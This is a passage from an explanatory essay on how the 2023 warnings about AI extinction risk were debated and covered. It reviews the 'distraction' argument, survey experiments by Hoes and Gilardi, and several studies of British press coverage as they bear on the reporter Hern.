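Gebru and her co-authors made the distraction argument more fully than anyone else that spring. They listed harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduced oppression and made public information less reliable, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies document their training data and model designs, and to hold them liable for what their products do. They thought the people most affected should have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems. They wrote that the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" rather than inevitable.

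Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they felt were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Their claim that the letter addressed none of the current harms goes too far, since it mentions propaganda and calls for audits and liability. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a former White House adviser, told Hendrix that he would have liked the pause to cover systems already in use.

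Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, suspected that the distraction was deliberate. She told the Science Media Centre that blaming a future machine took the blame off the people and companies building today's systems, just as governments were drafting rules. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the emphasis on extinction drew attention away from the erosion of democracy, which certain chief executives did not want to face.

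Supporters of the warnings mostly replied that people can worry about present and future risks at once. The Future of Life Institute called them "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks had taken the same view when he released the extinction statement. Price admitted that time and money are finite, but thought this favoured a coordinated approach, because the same regulators would have to handle both kinds of risk and early decisions can constrain later ones. Among the critics, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher whose work the pause letter cites, had also linked the two, arguing that existing AI could already affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

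Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed some participants five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, others five about immediate harms, and others five about benefits. A control group saw none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

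As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what one would expect if they distracted people from those harms. The effect on immediate harms was smaller in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen.

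In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this, but half of the 3,000 people in the second were British and everyone in the third was American, so the effect could differ between the countries.

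Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that reading a few alarming headlines makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Existential risk even seems to attract less attention than closer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rises when messages focus on harms such as disrupted employment and damaged mental health. They also found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

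Neither team measured Aitken's main worry. A participant can give both kinds of risk a high score, but a regulator with a small staff has to choose which to work on first. Months of coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee partly accepted the distraction argument. The committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, but it would not rule out catastrophic risks. Finding out whether the warnings displaced anything would require tracing where research money, parliamentary time and news coverage went, and news coverage is the easiest of these to count.

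## How Hern and the British press weighed the warnings

### Hern's views on record

There appears to be no independent account of what Hern thought in 2023 about existential risk, near-term harms or the accusation of hype. He was one of the few Guardian writers with more than 20 articles on AI between 2010 and early 2021, but his two reports on the warnings were news stories, in which reporters mostly relate what other people think.

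The later record is only slightly fuller. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics (LSE), cites Hern's Guardian report of 10 April 2024 about new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral to support the point that ChatGPT's launch set off a race to release competing products. Such a race was one of the pause letter's complaints a year earlier, but reporting on it would not show that Hern thought it would end badly.

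Hern was a guest on the British politics podcast *Oh God, What Now?* after he moved to The Economist, so no earlier than September 2024, in an episode whose title ended "Will it kill us all or make us rich?" The presenters' questions included how far off artificial general intelligence was, which jobs it would wipe out, and what would happen if economic growth reached 30% a year. A listener who posted about the episode on the Mac Power Users forum, under the heading *The ultimate AI explainer*, thought Hern "extremely well informed" and in close touch with the people developing the leading models. Such contacts can help a reporter check a company's claims, but they can also make him too ready to believe them. The presenters' questions and the listener's praise don't show how Hern answered the question in the title.

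### The LSE study and Marche's opinion piece

Researchers have studied British newspapers more closely than they have studied Hern. Horváthová searched a database for British newspaper articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "extinction" and "doomsday". The search covered 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement. She found 423 articles and kept 196, from 33 newspapers, after removing those that matched only by accident. The Daily Mail published 32 of them, the Independent 31 and the Guardian 30. The weekly number of articles rose over the six months and peaked in May.

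Most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing, and relatively few made it their main topic. This is probably her most useful finding about the press as a whole, because it draws on the full set. She then chose five articles for critical discourse analysis, which examines how the language of a text reflects and supports power. The five, none of them by Hern, were a Daily Mail feature on whether AI could destroy humanity, the Independent's report on the extinction statement, a Times article by two Oxford professors on how to contain AI, a piece in the Scottish Herald about what Scottish politicians should do, and a Guardian opinion piece by Stephen Marche.

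Marche is an essayist and novelist. The Guardian published his piece on 15 May 2023, after Hinton left Google and before the extinction statement. According to Horváthová, he called talk of human extinction "silly" and "a distraction", and compared the fear of AI to religious belief. He also argued that predicting doom was a kind of advertising that could bring technology companies credibility and investment. As earlier examples of misleading excitement, he cited claims that WeWork would transform commercial property and that cryptocurrency would transform banking. He thought the real problems were misinformation and economic inequality, which were older than AI and needed political answers.

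Marche made both the hype charge and the distraction argument in one article. Horváthová noticed an awkward point in it. Marche ended by calling AI an "alien" that even its engineers did not fully understand, and the Future of Life Institute had given much the same reason for wanting a pause. The Guardian gave space to a forceful critic of the warnings that May, but this is not evidence of what Hern believed, since newspapers publish opinion pieces that their own reporters may disagree with.

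### Whom the newspapers quoted

Horváthová found that all five articles relied on statements by a few prominent people, many of whom had money or careers invested in AI. Altman, Musk and Hinton were mentioned often. The articles typically presented existential risk by quoting somebody influential, said little about how a catastrophe might happen, and then moved on to other subjects, such as jobs or competition with China. They cited only men, all from richer countries, and rarely cited anyone outside computing, the AI industry or government.

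Her complaint is most persuasive about the Independent's report on the extinction statement. In 439 words, the paper quoted Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, without considering what the three from AI companies might gain from the warning. It had to say who signed the statement, but critics were not hard to find, as the Science Media Centre's collection of comments shows.

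She also wrote that only Marche really questioned the intentions of the people giving the warnings. The Daily Mail's feature did accuse Silicon Valley of cynically following money, and it concluded that people should abandon AI development altogether. But it accepted the warnings that some leaders of AI companies had endorsed.

British reporting on AI relied on industry sources well before the pause letter. Horváthová cites an analysis by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of UK coverage in the first eight months of 2018, in which 33% of sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Journalists also tended to mention the same few academics. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* that in both Britain and the United States, the ten most mentioned AI scholars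 in a sample of 150 highly cited academics accounted for more than 70% of the sample's news mentions.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, surveyed about 200 UK newspaper articles published since 2007 that mentioned AI and used the phrase "existential risk". The main voices for most of that time were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Stephen Hawking, joined by Musk from 2015. Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had set up a centre in Cambridge in 2012 to study such risks, and some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Hinton and Altman became major figures in this coverage only in 2023.

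Rees, Hawking and Bostrom were prominent earlier in the debate about existential risk, so it is hard to argue that the press got the story from AI companies. By May 2023, however, the news was that people who built AI were alarmed by it, and reporters had to quote them to cover it. Critics could more fairly object that some articles quoted nobody else.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the Times article in Horváthová's set, had offered an alternative to both the dramatic warnings and the dismissals. He argued in the Guardian in January 2015 that a program did not need to reflect in order to wreak havoc, and pointed to Ebola and HIV, which replicate without intelligence. Nerlich thought him a lone voice in increasingly alarmist coverage. Shadbolt's argument could have helped readers in 2023 because it separates whether a system is dangerous from whether it has a mind.

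Horváthová's conclusions call for some caution. She acknowledged that five texts cannot represent 196, and another researcher might have chosen a different five. She was open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant, abstract outcomes, and said she began the project because of the newspapers' interest in an AI apocalypse. She was therefore looking for a fault she already believed was there. Her definition of existential risk was also broad enough to include discussion of autonomous weapons, which need not threaten humanity as a whole.

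Horváthová also wrote, mistakenly, that Bostrom had founded the Future of Life Institute. Nerlich describes him as the founding director of a different body, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The mistake matters somewhat to Horváthová's argument that the articles cited a connected group of people and organisations without telling readers about the connections. It does not affect her counts of articles or her observation about whom the five texts quoted.

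### Counting danger and counting extinction

Roe and Perkins (2023) give a much more alarming picture of the same months in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They collected 671 headlines about AI from UK news outlets between January and May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 248 headlines (37%), warned of impending danger. Another 26% explained the technology, 13% described its benefits, and 11% concerned its failures and misuse. The monthly total rose from 38 headlines in January to 195 in May.

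The "impending danger" category also includes near-term harms such as job losses, so the share of headlines about existential risk must have been smaller than 37%. Its examples include an Independent headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk.

Roe and Perkins considered some of these headlines sensational because they thought predictions of society's imminent destruction overstated the risk. But a headline can accurately report Musk's warning whether or not he was right. Counting such headlines shows how often readers saw warnings of danger, but judging how much those warnings exaggerated requires knowing how large the danger is.

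Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, came closer to measuring coverage of existential risk. They gathered English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and identified 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative impact of AI. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European articles and 7.24% of the full set. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 52.2% of the European articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 34.3%. An article could count in more than one category.

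Several differences explain the gap between 37% and 9.0%. Roe and Perkins looked only at headlines, which are written to attract attention in a few words, whereas Allaham and his colleagues used whole articles. The 37% covers any kind of looming danger, while the 9.0% covers only existential risk. The headlines came from five months of intense interest in AI, but the articles came from almost three years, including quieter periods before ChatGPT. The 9.0% is also for Europe rather than Britain.

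The two studies also calculated their percentages from different totals. Roe and Perkins used all headlines about AI, but Allaham and his colleagues used only articles that reported harm, which makes existential risk look more common than it was in AI news generally. Their 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles they collected. These figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, did most of the sorting. The researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples that people had identified.

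Horváthová's total of 196 articles and Nerlich's of about 200 are similar only by coincidence. Nerlich's articles span 16 years and had to contain the exact phrase "existential risk", while Horváthová's span six months and could contain any of many alternatives, including "rogue", "apocalypse" and "superintelligence". Neither total can be converted into a percentage of AI coverage, because both researchers searched only for articles that used such words.

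In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared six countries and found that 38.0% of the British articles on AI's negative impacts dealt with malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, 36.8% with socioeconomic and environmental harms, and 21.2% with discrimination and toxic content. They grouped extinction with ordinary failures of AI systems, such as chatbot safeguards that users can easily break. The highest shares for that category were 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States, so the British share for extinction alone must have been below 20%.

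These results count against the strongest version of the distraction argument, at least for the news, because near-term harms received far more coverage than existential risk. But near-term harms might have received even more if nobody had warned of extinction. The sample also left out paywalled articles, so it provides little evidence about papers such as The Times.

Coverage became more fearful after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites in Britain, the United States and India, including the Guardian, the BBC and the Daily Mail. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% in the six months before the launch to 44.8% in the six months after. Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences containing such language. One judged AI to be the source of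 the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar.

Much of the increase concerned specific misuse, such as fraud, which ChatGPT had made easier. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sample. This fits Horváthová's observation that articles mentioned existential risk without explaining how it might come about.

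Other research suggests that the coverage was neither wholly fearful nor wholly enthusiastic. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) identifies "Human-Like", "Revolutionary" and "Important" among the frames in UK news about generative AI, meaning the aspects of the subject that reports emphasize. None of these three is necessarily a warning. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found their reporting more nuanced and critical than researchers had assumed.

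### From the newspapers to one reporter

The studies describe the setting in which Hern worked, and their closest evidence on him is their data on the Guardian, his newspaper. Roe and Perkins placed 31 of its 97 headlines (32%) in the category of impending danger, slightly below the 37% for all outlets. The headlines still showed little enthusiasm for the technology, since only five described benefits, while 14 concerned failures or misuse.

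None of this can fairly be credited to Hern or held against him. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines, and Roe and Perkins did not sort the headlines they studied by reporter. Ryazanov and colleagues left authors' names out of their data. Horváthová considered authorship when she grouped her articles, and noted that Anthony Cuthbertson, who wrote the Independent's report on the extinction statement, was the most frequent writer in her set. Hern therefore wrote fewer of the articles than Cuthbertson, but this does not show that he was more careful or less alarmed.

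An average can also hide differences in quality between reporters. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that research gives some support to complaints about the coverage as a whole, but acknowledges that some journalists are highly respected for their work on AI.

To judge Hern's reporting, a researcher would have to read his articles in full and record whom he quoted, how much room he gave critics, and whether he explained how the feared catastrophe might happen. Reading one article at a time could still mislead, because newspapers often spread their coverage of a dispute over several days and several writers. Kari Paul, for example, wrote the Guardian's follow-up on the pause letter. If Hern's report on the letter quoted few critics, that might reflect how the paper divided the work or how few people had responded by then.
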